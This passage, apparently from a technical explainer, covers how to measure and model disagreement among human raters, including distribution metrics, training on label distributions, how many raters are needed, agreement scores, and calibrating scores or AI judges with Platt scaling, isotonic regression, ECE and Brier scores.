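| Predicted share of "fair" | Same answer as the vote? | Cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 45% | No | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
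| 60% | Yes | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

The 45% prediction scores better than the 90% one on all three measures, although only the 90% prediction picks the same answer as the vote. A prediction that exactly matches the raters' distribution still has a cross-entropy of 0.67, which is the entropy of that distribution. Entropy measures how evenly the labels are spread, and it is zero when everyone agrees. Subtracting it from the cross-entropy leaves the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for an exact match. Cross-entropy and KL divergence become infinite if a program gives zero probability to an answer that any rater chose.

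Unlike these measures, Wasserstein distance accounts for the order of answers on a rating scale. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) defines it as the minimum work needed to turn one distribution into another. On a five-point scale, moving a tenth of the raters from 1 to 5 produces a Wasserstein distance four times as large as moving them from 1 to 2, whereas the Manhattan distance is the same. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports that a competition on predicting disagreement switched from cross-entropy to Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for scales.

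Entropy correlation measures whether a program's predictions tend to be more uncertain on items that raters disagree about more. It is the correlation across items between the entropy of the program's predictions and the entropy of the raters' labels.

### Training programs on distributions

A model that learns to predict the majority answer does not thereby learn how people's answers are distributed. Nie and colleagues found that, on one of their test sets, several leading language models of 2020 matched the distribution of human labels no better than a program that gave every answer the same probability. The models picked the majority answer about 90% of the time on the items where people agreed most, but only about half the time on the items where they agreed least.

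Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image classifier on the label distributions in CIFAR-10H and found that they were more accurate, on average, than versions trained on single labels. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary test images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less familiar ones, such as a zebra that the classifier should label as a horse. These gains are small, but accuracy was measured against the images' category labels, so the classifiers did more than reproduce the raters' uncertainty.

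Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, hard images from CIFAR-10H and ratings of politeness. Accuracy, measured against the majority answer, rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and barely changed on the others. The researchers report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but their detailed results show 32% for the images, 13% for the sentence pairs and 16% for politeness, which averages about 20%. Entropy correlation improved on all three, most on the sentence pairs, from 0.13 to 0.28.

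*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* tested a cheaper substitute called label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the probability from the majority answer and spreads it evenly over all answers. Smoothing brought predictions closer to the raters' distributions, but entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at every smoothing strength, about the same as with majority labels. Training on the real distributions raised it to 0.64. Smoothing adds the same doubt to every item, so a program cannot learn from it which items are doubtful.

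Preliminary results on political argument are similar. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, had people look for unstated premises and conclusions in 1,482 tweets about covid and immigration. Training on the raters' disagreement improved detection most on the tweets they found hardest to agree on.

Such training cannot correct a mistake that most raters share. A program trained on the labels about road repairs will learn to give "true" a probability of 90%.

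### How many raters are enough

The number of raters needed depends on what the researcher wants to measure. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation* trained models on the labels of 3 to 100 raters per item from ChaosNLI. Training on all 100 raters' labels gave better results than training on majority labels. The percentages below show how much of that improvement each smaller group of raters achieved.

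| Raters per item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few raters can estimate fairly well. Ranking items by how much they divide people also requires good estimates of the smaller shares. The programs learned from more than 2,000 items, so errors in individual distributions could partly cancel out. The study used all 100 raters' labels to choose the best version of each program, so a project with only three raters per item might do worse.

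The number of raters needed differs for other purposes. Aroyo and Welty found that the overall pattern of labels stabilised at about 15 raters per sentence. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that 20 were enough for a reasonably reliable estimate of how far groups of raters are polarised, though some instability remained however many were added. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) studied how many raters a reliable statistical test needs. On DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, the best number of raters for one measure rose from 40 to 100 per item when the analysis tracked each rater's behaviour across items.

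Estimating the distribution of labels for a single item takes many raters. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen residents call the toll fair, the share in the whole city could still be between about 50% and 69%.

### Findings that change with the level of agreement

Kellert and colleagues found that conclusions about people can depend on which items a researcher includes. People in Ecuador and Peru gave 6,323 answers to questions about covid, and four students scored the answers by how well they matched official health guidance. The researchers then grouped the questions by how closely the students agreed.

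| | All questions | High agreement | Medium agreement | Low agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate country | Ecuador | Ecuador, by more | Peru | Smaller difference |
| More accurate area | Urban | Urban, by more | Rural | No difference |
| Effect of education | Yes | Strong | None | Weaker |

Kellert and colleagues conclude that researchers need strong perspectivism for valid results. The reversals are a good reason not to rely on the overall averages alone, but disagreement may not have caused the reversals. The questions differ between agreement levels, and rural respondents may have known more about the topics in the medium-agreement group of questions. All four raters were undergraduates at the same American university, so they may have shared ideas about what makes a good answer.

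Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) point out in *STABLEVAL* that leaving out a few raters may also reorder AI systems with similar scores, because one vote can decide an item. Their method uses error tables like those of Dawid and Skene but keeps the resulting probabilities, which makes rankings less sensitive to the choice of raters. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of being partly correct earns 0.8 if partly correct answers get half credit. But the method still assumes that each answer has one true level of quality, so the 0.8 expresses uncertainty about that level, not a range of valid opinions.

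### One distribution or several

A pooled distribution does not show who gave which answer. Suppose five of the ten people who judged the toll's fairness drive into the centre. The 60% who call it fair could be three drivers and three non-drivers, or one driver and all five non-drivers. The difference would probably matter to a city council, and it also matters for scores that reward agreement between groups that usually disagree.

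Xu and Jurgens describe methods that predict a separate answer for each group or each rater. They warn against assuming that a person's group determines their answer. One study they cite found that moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did, and others found that demographic details explained little of the variation on tasks such as word similarity. Predicting each rater's labels avoids this assumption, but it requires enough labels from each person to learn their habits, and it is little help in predicting the labels of people who never took part.

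## Building an agreement score and fitting it to labels

An agreement score reduces a label distribution to one number. Researchers use such scores to decide which items need a second look. A score usually differs from the probability that the statement is true, so nine in ten raters saying "true" doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that it is. But a researcher who has reference answers (answers to check against, such as the toll's accounts) for some of the items can work out what probability a score of 0.9 corresponds to.

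### Three scores for one item

The leading share is the share of raters who gave the most common answer. The pairwise rate is the share of matching pairs that Fleiss's kappa averages over items, or the chance that two random raters agree. If n raters label an item and nₐ of them choose answer a, then:

Pairwise rate = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The third score uses entropy, which rises as the labels spread out. Dividing it by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score that rises with agreement. For yes/no labels, the largest value is log 2, or 0.69.

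| Statement about the toll | Split | Leading share | Pairwise rate | Entropy | 1 − entropy / log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It made a surplus (true) | 9–1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| It paid mostly for road repairs (false) | 9–1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| It has reduced traffic | 5–5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0 |
| It is fair | 6–4 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

For yes/no questions with the same number of raters, all three scores rank the items in the same order, so the choice between them matters little. With more than two possible answers, the rankings can differ. Splits of 6–4–0 and 6–2–2 have the same leading share, but their pairwise rates are 0.47 and 0.38, because the pairwise rate also depends on whether the dissenters agree with one another.

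Numerical answers need a tolerance, since people rarely give exactly the same figure. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, score the share of answers that fall close enough to the median. If five people put the toll's yearly revenue at 40, 41, 42, 43 and 60 million, four of them are within 5% of the median, and the score is 0.8. A stricter tolerance would lower it. (Scores can also depend on who agrees. Community Notes, the system on X in which users rate notes on disputed posts, favours notes that people with different outlooks both find helpful.)

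### Why a few raters look too united

Suppose a city is evenly divided over whether its toll is fair, and a researcher asks two residents. The leading share is 1 if they agree and 0.5 if they disagree. Each happens half the time, so the leading share averages 0.75, although its true value in the city is 0.5. The pairwise rate is 1 if they agree and 0 if they disagree, so it averages 0.5, which is the true chance that two residents agree.

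| Raters asked | Average leading share | Average pairwise rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

If we asked ten residents of an evenly divided city, the more popular answer would therefore get an average share of 0.62. The six-to-four vote on fairness is about what we'd expect if the population had no majority.

Khanbayov and Kurban prove that this happens in general, as long as raters answer independently. The truly most popular answer's share of the sample is correct on average. The leading share is never lower than that share, and it is higher whenever a less popular answer happens to come out ahead, so its average is too high unless everyone always gives the same answer. In their example, four answers have true shares of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. The leading share is too high by an average of 17 percentage points with two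 raters and 4 with eight.

The pairwise rate has no such bias because it doesn't depend on which answer is most common. Each pair of raters has the same chance of matching, so the expected average over all pairs equals the true rate, however many raters there are. With two possible answers, the true rate is at least 0.5, but an even split among ten raters gives 0.44. Such low values offset the high ones from splits that are lopsided by chance. Entropy does have this bias towards too much agreement. For two residents of the divided city, it averages 0.35, when the true value is 0.69.

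The pairwise rate is unbiased but not necessarily precise. With two raters it can only be 0 or 1, so it provides very little information about one item, though the average over many items is sound. The pairwise rate also doesn't directly give the leading share. Khanbayov and Kurban show that the true leading share lies between the true pairwise rate and its square root, so a true pairwise rate of 0.8 corresponds to a leading share of 0.80 to 0.89.

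The bias matters most when some items have more raters than others. Items with three raters will look less contested by leading share than items with ten, even if people disagree about them equally.

### Turning a score into a probability

Suppose ten raters label many claims about city spending, and an auditor checks each claim against the accounts. A researcher leaves out the ties and takes 100 claims at each of the five remaining leading shares, from 60% to 100%. For each leading share, the table gives the share of claims for which the leading answer was right and the probability assigned by each of three fitting methods.

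| Leading share | Leading answer right | Logistic | Binning | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 55% | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 66% | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 62% | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 78% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 90% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At every level of agreement, the leading share overstates the probability that the leading answer is correct. Even when all ten raters agree, they are wrong on one claim in ten.

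Logistic fitting is also known as Platt scaling, after John Platt, who proposed it in 1999. It assumes that the probability of being right follows an S-shaped curve:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

Here s is the score, a moves the curve sideways and b sets how steep it is. The researcher chooses the a and b that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. For these claims a is about −2.37 and b about 4.12, so a score of 0.9 becomes a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.34), or 0.79. The method can work with fairly few items because it estimates only two numbers. But the data may not follow the curve. At a score of 0.8, the fitted probability is ten points above the share of answers that were right.

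Binning groups items with similar scores and uses the share of correct answers in each group as its probability. It makes no assumption about the shape of the relationship between score and probability. Here, it gives a claim on which eight raters agree a lower probability than one on which seven agree. This is probably due to chance, since a difference of four percentage points could easily arise with only 100 claims in each bin.

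Isotonic regression allows any shape as long as the probability never falls when the score rises. Among all such fits, it picks the one with the smallest squared error. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, describe the usual way to compute it, known as pool adjacent violators. (They use it for another purpose, to bring a program's scores into line with a ranking based on people's judgments.) The procedure goes through the values from lowest to highest. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the procedure replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until nothing is out of order. In the example, only the second and third bins are out of order:

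(66 + 62) / 200 = 0.64

The new value is above 0.55 and below 0.78, so the procedure stops. If the bins had different sizes, the larger one would get more weight in the average. The drawback of pooling is that scores of 0.7 and 0.8 now give the same probability.

With all three methods, the fit depends on the number of raters as well as on the raters themselves. It corrects for the upward bias of the leading share if future items also have ten raters, but it would not correct properly for items with three.

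The isotonic fit gives a probability of 78% to both statements about the toll that had nine-to-one votes. It would also turn the six-to-four vote into a 55% probability that the toll is fair. That 55% has no clear meaning, because the researcher fitted the score to claims that the accounts could settle, and they can't settle whether the toll is fair.

### Measuring how good the fit is

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the probability given and the share that was right, with larger bins counting for more:

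ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average probability in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b and N is the total number of items. For the unfitted leading share, the five gaps are 0.05, 0.04, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.10. The bins are the same size, so the ECE is their plain average, 0.098.

The result can depend on the choice of bins. Suppose there are two equal groups of claims, one scored 0.6 and the other 0.7, and that 70% of the first group and 60% of the second are right. In separate bins, each group would be off by 0.10. In a single bin, the average score would be 0.65 and 65% of the claims would be right, so the gap would vanish. Small bins can show a gap even when the scores are well calibrated, because the share of right answers varies by chance. With bins of 100 items, even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.8 would show an average gap of about 0.03.

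A more serious weakness is that a useless score can have an ECE of zero. The leading answer was right for 351 of the 500 claims. A program that gave every claim a probability of 0.702 would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use it to decide which claims to check.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is harder to satisfy this way. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability given and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. In a bin where a share q of the answers were right, it works out as:

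q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is small only if nearly all the answers in the bin were right or nearly all were wrong, which happens when the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The second term is the squared calibration gap. For the unfitted score of 0.9, the first term is 0.172 and the second is 0.014.

| Probability given to each claim | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Leading share, unfitted | 0.098 | 0.206 |
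| Logistic fit | 0.043 | 0.197 |
| Binning | 0 | 0.194 |
| Isotonic fit | 0 | 0.194 |
| 0.702 for every claim | 0 | 0.209 |

The constant ties for the best ECE but has the worst Brier score of the five, though not by much, because the leading share only modestly predicts which of these answers are right.

AUROC measures ranking separately. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the constant and 0.66 for the leading share. Fitting barely changes AUROC because it mostly adjusts the scores without reordering them.

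*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports both AUROC and ECE for AI judges that decide whether an answer meets a stated criterion. One judge had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the wording and the test set, and an ECE of 0.056 to 0.096. Another ranked answers about as well, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.89, but had a higher ECE of 0.084 to 0.148, a difference that AUROC alone would not have shown.

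### Separate items for fitting and testing

Binning is guaranteed an ECE of zero in the table because it sets each bin's probability to the fraction of that bin's claims labeled right. The ECE would be zero even if the auditor had labeled the claims by coin toss. To measure how well a fit works, a researcher has to test it on items not used in the fitting.

When reference answers are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. The researcher splits the items into, for example, five parts, fits on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Related items should stay in the same part, because if 20 claims come from one announcement and some land on each side of the split, the test will be too easy.

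Choosing AI judges by how well they match human labels is also a kind of fitting. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how AI models respond to people in crisis, compared 455 possible panels of three AI judges and kept the one that best matched three clinicians. With so many panels, some were bound to match well by luck. The winner's average kappa with the clinicians was 0.732 on the 75 tasks used to choose it, and 0.726 when the researchers repeated the selection with some tasks held back. The small drop suggests that luck played little part, which the researchers could not have known from the first figure alone.

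Held-back items from the same collection still don't show how a fit will work on a different topic. Suppose 80 of the 100 claims with a score of 0.9 are ordinary ones, on which nine-to-one majorities are right 95% of the time. The other 20 repeat a misleading announcement, and the majorities are right on only 10% of those. Together that gives the 78% in the table:

(0.8 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.10) = 0.78

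On a new topic where half the claims repeat something misleading, the same majorities would be right only 52.5% of the time. A fitted probability of 0.78 would then be far too high, even though the raters and the score haven't changed.

Some evidence suggests that learned adjustments transfer unevenly. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that learns from human scores which AI judges to use for each item. The researchers tested it on two sources of summaries that it had not learned from, measuring how closely its ranking matched people's (1 is a perfect match). It scored 0.70 on one source, where a fixed jury scored 0.64, but 0.63 on the other, where the jury scored 0.68.

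Changing the raters can also invalidate a fit. This is easy to do by accident with AI raters, since a new prompt or model version is in effect a new rater. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that small design choices such as these could move results by 12 to 85 percentage points. After a change of that size, the old fit is probably useless.

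### Fitting an AI jury to hospital specialists

The same methods work when the target is a human rating instead of a right answer. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare ten AI models' diagnoses of 300 cases from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Each diagnosis needed up to four scores, so the comparison required more than 10,000 judgments, far too many for specialists to make.

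Panels of two specialists agreed on a diagnosis for each case and then scored one AI diagnosis against it. They also scored 30 diagnoses by the hospital's ward doctors. The scores ran from 1 to 5 and covered the diagnosis, the list of alternatives considered, the reasoning and patient safety. A jury of three AI models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) scored the same 330 diagnoses, using the panel's diagnosis as the reference.

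The jury ranked the diagnoses in much the same order as the panels, with a rank correlation of 0.68 for the diagnosis score, but was about one point stricter. The correlation for a second human panel, which rescored 30 of the cases, was 0.40, though that is too few cases to be sure of the difference.

Fitting works best on a consistent offset like this one. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) fitted 12 isotonic regressions, one for each of the three jury models on each of the four scores, and tested them by five-fold cross-validation. The offset and the typical error both fell significantly. Rank correlation did not change significantly, as expected, because isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores. On the 30 cases that the second panel also scored, the fitted jury matched the first panels' scores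 at least as well as the second panel did.

Fitting also brought the scores closer together. On a weighted average of the scores, GPT-5.1, the best model, rose from 3.35 to 4.01, and the ward doctors rose from 2.50 to 3.57, so the gap between them shrank from 0.85 to 0.44. Overall, the difference between best and worst fell from 29% to 13%. Bassett and colleagues attribute this to the fit raising scores that cannot go above 5. Another likely cause is that a fitted score is the average panel score for all diagnoses that got the same jury score, and averages vary less than individual scores.

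The squeeze affects how many diagnoses count as dangerous. With a cut-off of 2 on the jury's original scale, 22% of the ward doctors' diagnoses and 10% to 18% of each model's counted as a severe safety risk. On the fitted scale, the researchers moved the cut-off to 2.5, and the rate for the same diagnoses fell below 3% for the doctors and every model. They note that the new cut-off is in effect much stricter about what counts as severe.

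These results show that the jury can stand in for these specialists at this hospital, but not that the specialists were right. More senior doctors reviewed 20 cases, which the researchers picked because the panels and the AI models had disagreed most on them. Nine of the ten models came closer to the senior doctors' diagnoses than the panels did, but because of how the cases were picked, this is weak evidence about the other 280.

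### Right on average, wrong about the threshold

The hospital jury started with useful information, partly because it could compare each diagnosis with the panel's own. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) examined a harder case, in which AI judges had no such reference. Its data came from a survey in which US workers rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that the response was usable without edits. The researchers compared 33 versions of AI judges with the workers on 4,501 ratings.

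All 33 judges did better than chance at predicting which of two responses a worker would prefer, and the best got 65.8% of pairs right. A simple program trained on the words in earlier responses got 64.3%. But workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the share each judge found acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. The paper gives the example of a worker who rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and a judge that rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the summaries in the same order, but the worker accepts three of them and the judge accepts none.

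Lyu and Thompson then fitted the judges' scores to the workers' ratings with isotonic regression, using five-fold cross-validation that kept each task's responses together. For every judge with nearly complete data, the average error fell to 0.003 points or less. The fitted scores still predicted individual ratings poorly. The best judge's fitted scores explained 8.5% of the variation, with a typical error of 1.85 points, compared with 1.94 for always guessing the average rating.

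The judges' scores may reflect more than 8.5% of what makes a response good, because only one worker rated each response and another worker might have given a different rating. Some of the unexplained variation is therefore disagreement among workers, which no judge could predict. With a single rating per response, there is no way to tell how much.

Fitting to the average also failed to recover the share of acceptable responses. Counting fitted scores of 7 or more gave a share that was off by a median of 10.7 percentage points, and by 39.6 for the worst judge. If workers rate six responses at 8 and four at 4, and a judge cannot distinguish among the ten, a well-fitted judge gives them all the correct average of 6.4. None reaches 7, so the judge's acceptance rate is 0% when the workers' is 60%. Something similar happened in the real data, where a program that gave every response the average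 rating from a separate set, 6.92, was almost unbiased but had an acceptance rate of 0%.

The remedy is to fit the quantity the study will report. Lyu and Thompson turned each rating into a yes or no, according to whether it reached 7, and fitted the probability of a yes. The average of those probabilities came within 0.1 points of the workers' acceptance rate for every judge. But a constant prediction did just as well, as it did for the claims about city spending, so this result is not evidence that the judges were useful.

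The choice of judge raises the same issue. In another test, the researchers repeatedly picked a judge using half of the tasks and checked its unfitted acceptance rate on the other half. The average error was 10.5 points when they picked the judge that ordered responses best, and 17.3 when they picked the one with the smallest average bias, because that judge's scores bunched just above the threshold. Picking the judge with the most accurate acceptance rate cut the error to 5.8 points, and that judge ordered responses almost as well as the best one.

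## What calibration means when raters disagree or err

Suppose a program gives a probability of 80% to each of 100 statements about city spending. Eight in ten raters call each statement true, and the city's accounts show that 60 of the statements are true. The 80% could be a prediction of any of three things.

| What the 80% is meant to predict | How often it happens | The program is |
|---|---|---|
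| The voted label is "true" | 100% | Underconfident |
| A randomly chosen rater says "true" | 80% | Well calibrated |
| The statement is true | 60% | Overconfident |

Fitting to the voted labels would raise the 80% to 100%, fitting to a random rater's labels would leave it unchanged, and fitting to the accounts would lower it to 60%. Most researchers use the voted label because the standard methods take one right answer per item.

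### Why the usual error measure breaks down

Baan and colleagues object that expected calibration error (ECE) is ill-defined when people genuinely disagree, because no single label is correct. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) accept this objection and build on it in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*.

If 60% of residents consider each of many city charges fair and 40% disagree, a program that gives "fair" a probability of 60% every time matches their split exactly. But majority voting labels every charge "fair", so the program's ECE against those labels is 0.40. A program that gave "fair" a probability of 100% would have an ECE of zero, even though 40% of residents disagree with it each time.

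Using a random rater as the target removes this penalty, but a program can still reach an ECE of zero by giving every item the same average probability. Baan and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty item by item instead. Tao and colleagues keep ECE as a practical measure of the overconfidence a user would notice when checking the program against one person's answer. They draw 100 labels per item from the raters' distribution, calculate ECE for each draw and average the results. They also report the Brier score and cross-entropy against the whole distribution, both of which would penalise a program that gave every item the same probability.

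(They call a label drawn in this way the "true label". It is one rater's answer, and on a factual question it may be false.)

### What happens when researchers fit to votes

Tao and colleagues first studied the problem on artificial data with three groups of points. All raters agree in two of the groups, but in the middle group 70% choose one answer and 30% another, so the first answer wins every vote. They trained a small neural network on the majority-vote labels, then adjusted its probabilities to fit the majority-vote labels of separate points.

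One of their fitting methods, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it.

| Fitting method | ECE against votes | ECE against the label distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
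| Binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

Anyone who checked only the votes would conclude that all three methods had worked.

The error comes from the middle group. Its leading answer wins every vote, so the fit improves as the network's probability for that answer approaches 100%, although only 70% of raters chose it. Temperature scaling settled on a T of 0.62. To see what this does, take a network that gives the leading answer 80% when there are two possible answers. The raw scores then differ by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the new probability is:

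1 / (1 + e^(−1.39/0.62)) = 0.90

T would have to be about 1.64 to bring the 80% down to the raters' 70%. Collecting more voted labels wouldn't help, because the leading answer would win those votes too.

Under some simplifying assumptions, Tao and colleagues prove that voted labels make T too low whenever the network's confidence in the leading answer exceeds the share of raters who chose it. They also show that the error on an item should grow as its raters become more divided, and it did in three tests on real data sets and networks. On the ChaosNLI sentence pairs, the average gap between the network's confidence and the raters' share was 19 to 25 percentage points, depending on how divided the raters were.

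### Fitting to the way raters divide

The obvious remedy is to keep the same method but fit T to the share of raters who chose each answer, rather than treating the winning answer as 100% right. Tao and colleagues also tried a more flexible version that adjusts each answer's score using the scores of all the others.

Many data sets don't have enough labels to give these shares, but one label per item is enough if it comes from a randomly chosen rater. Across 1,000 items on which 70% of raters give the leading answer, about 700 of the single labels will match that answer, whereas all 1,000 labels chosen by vote would. One label is very little evidence of how raters divide on that item, but temperature scaling estimates only one number and uses all the items to do so.

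If a data set has kept only the voted labels, Tao and colleagues suggest using the network's own uncertainty. When the network gives the voted labels an average probability of 80%, their method spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all the answers. With ten answers, the target becomes 82% for the voted answer and 2% for each of the others.

The table gives ECE against the label distribution for one network on each of two data sets with real human labels, the CIFAR-10H photographs and ChaosNLI.

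| Target of the fit | CIFAR-10H | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
| No fitting | 4.97% | 27.79% |
| Voted labels | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| One random rater per item | 1.45% | 2.82% |
| All raters' labels | 1.51% | 3.22% |
| All raters' labels, flexible method | 1.25% | 2.57% |
| Voted labels softened by the network's doubt | 1.57% | 4.16% |

Fitting to votes did less harm here than in the artificial example. It reduced the error against the label distribution on both data sets, because the networks were overconfident even when measured against the votes. On the photographs, fitting to voted labels gave a T of 2.03 and fitting to the raters' shares gave 3.18, so fitting to votes corrected only part of the overconfidence.

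A more flexible method did not compensate for fitting to the wrong target. When Tao and colleagues gave each photograph its own temperature but still fitted to votes, the error was 4.40%, slightly higher than with a single temperature.

The softened votes are the least reliable remedy, since the network's uncertainty may not resemble the raters'. In one test on skin lesions, they reduced the error only from 17.0% to 15.5%, while fitting to all the labels reduced it to 7.1%. The dermatologists in that test were simulated, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that softened votes can work much less well than the full set of labels.

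In *TwinTrack*, Kirscher, Ertl and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from real experts. They used medical scans on which five experts had each outlined pancreatic tumours. They fitted a program's probabilities on 40 scans and tested them on 64. Fitting the probabilities to the share of experts who marked each point as tumour lowered ECE from 0.0156 to 0.0147. The gain looks small partly because most points in a scan are obviously not tumour. Fitting them to one expert's outlines raised ECE to 0.0209, so one fixed expert is a poor substitute for a randomly chosen one.

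Fitting to each expert separately and averaging the five results also gave 0.0209, which is odd because the average of five fitted curves should be close to a curve fitted to the average expert. Something besides the target may have differed between the methods.

Whether to fit a probability to the majority vote or to the share of raters who chose each label depends on what the probability is for. A website that wants to predict whether a committee will remove a comment by majority vote needs to fit to the vote, while one that wants to know how many readers will object needs the shares. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that improving calibration against one target can worsen it against the other.

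### When there is a right answer and raters miss it

Someone who wants to know whether a claim is true needs probabilities that match the truth, rather than raters' votes or shares. Suppose a rater says "true" to 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and a program gives a probability of 0.60 to each of 100 claims, of which 70 are true. The rater will say "true" to 59 claims, 56 of them true and 3 false. The program's 0.60 therefore nearly matches the rater's votes but is 0.10 below the fraction of claims that are true.

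The program's probability of 0.60 is one percentage point too high when judged by these labels, but it is actually ten points below the correct value of 0.70. Fitting the program to the labels would lower its probability to 0.59, further from the correct value.

Hanada and Futami correct for this by working backwards from the rater's error rates. Let a be the chance that the rater says "true" to a false claim, and b the chance that the rater says "true" to a true one. Then:

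Share labelled true = a + (b − a) × share really true

Share really true = (share labelled true − a) / (b − a) = (0.59 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.70

The same formula can correct each label separately. A "true" label becomes (1 − 0.10)/0.70, or 1.29, and a "false" label becomes −0.14. Both values fall outside the range of a probability, but the corrected labels average 0.70 over the 100 claims. A researcher can use them in place of the original labels to calculate ECE or to fit a program.

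With this rater, the share of claims labelled true is correct only when a third of them are true. The share is too low above that point and too high below it, so if a program were perfectly calibrated to the truth, its high scores would look too high and its low scores too low. Labelling more claims would not remove this bias. A majority vote among three such raters reduces it, but even if the raters err independently, the majority will label only about 64% of the claims true.

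The correction needs a and b to differ, and works best when they differ a lot. Dividing by 0.70 magnifies chance variation in the labels by a factor of 1.4. If the rates were 45% and 55%, the divisor would be 0.10 and the factor would be 10. The rates must also be the same whatever probability the program gives. Estimating the rates without verified answers requires the raters to err independently of one another, along with the other conditions for the Dawid-Skene model. A researcher who already knows the rates does not need that independence.

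Hanada and Futami tested the method on programs that predicted outcomes such as income and credit default, using four public data sets. They simulated two to four raters by changing some of the original labels at random. Before any fitting, the average ECE against the original labels was 8.0%. Fitting Platt scaling to the raters' average label raised it to 12.0%, but fitting it to corrected labels lowered it to 2.5%. On one data set, however, temperature scaling with corrected labels raised ECE from 10.7% to 12.1%.

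Simulated raters satisfy the method's assumptions by design, so a test on photographs from CIFAR-10N is more informative. Three people had labelled each photograph, and Hanada and Futami reduced the task to deciding whether it showed an animal or a vehicle. They estimated the raters' error rates from their labels alone, by applying Dawid-Skene to a separate set of photographs, and used the collection's original labels as reference answers.

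| Target of the binning | ECE against reference answers | ECE against raters' average labels |
|---|---|---|
| No fitting | 2.13% | 2.83% |
| Raters' average labels | 4.35% | 0.45% |
| Corrected labels | 0.47% | 4.29% |

Fitting the program to the raters made it look almost perfect by their standard but doubled its error against the reference answers. With corrected labels, the results were nearly the reverse. Hanada and Futami also estimated each program's error without the reference answers, and their estimates of 2.4%, 4.7% and 0.5% were close to the real figures.

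Tao and colleagues used photographs from the same original collection but moved the program's probabilities towards the share of raters who chose each label, while Hanada and Futami moved them away from the raters' average. Both can be right, because predicting what the next person will call a photograph is a different task from identifying what it shows. For the second task, Tao and colleagues' method may make a program too cautious about a blurry photograph of a cat.

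Hanada and Futami's correction, like Dawid-Skene, makes sense only if each item has one right answer, so it can't help decide whether the toll is fair.

### When errors depend on the item

Raters seldom make mistakes at the same rate on every claim. Suppose the rater still recognises 80% of true claims overall, but the program gives 0.60 mostly to obscure claims, and the rater recognises only 65% of the true ones among those. If 70 of 100 such claims are true, the rater will call 48.5 of them true on average, and the correction gives:

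(0.485 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.55

This is closer to the truth than the uncorrected 48.5%. But it would still lower the program's 0.60 when the right figure is 0.70.

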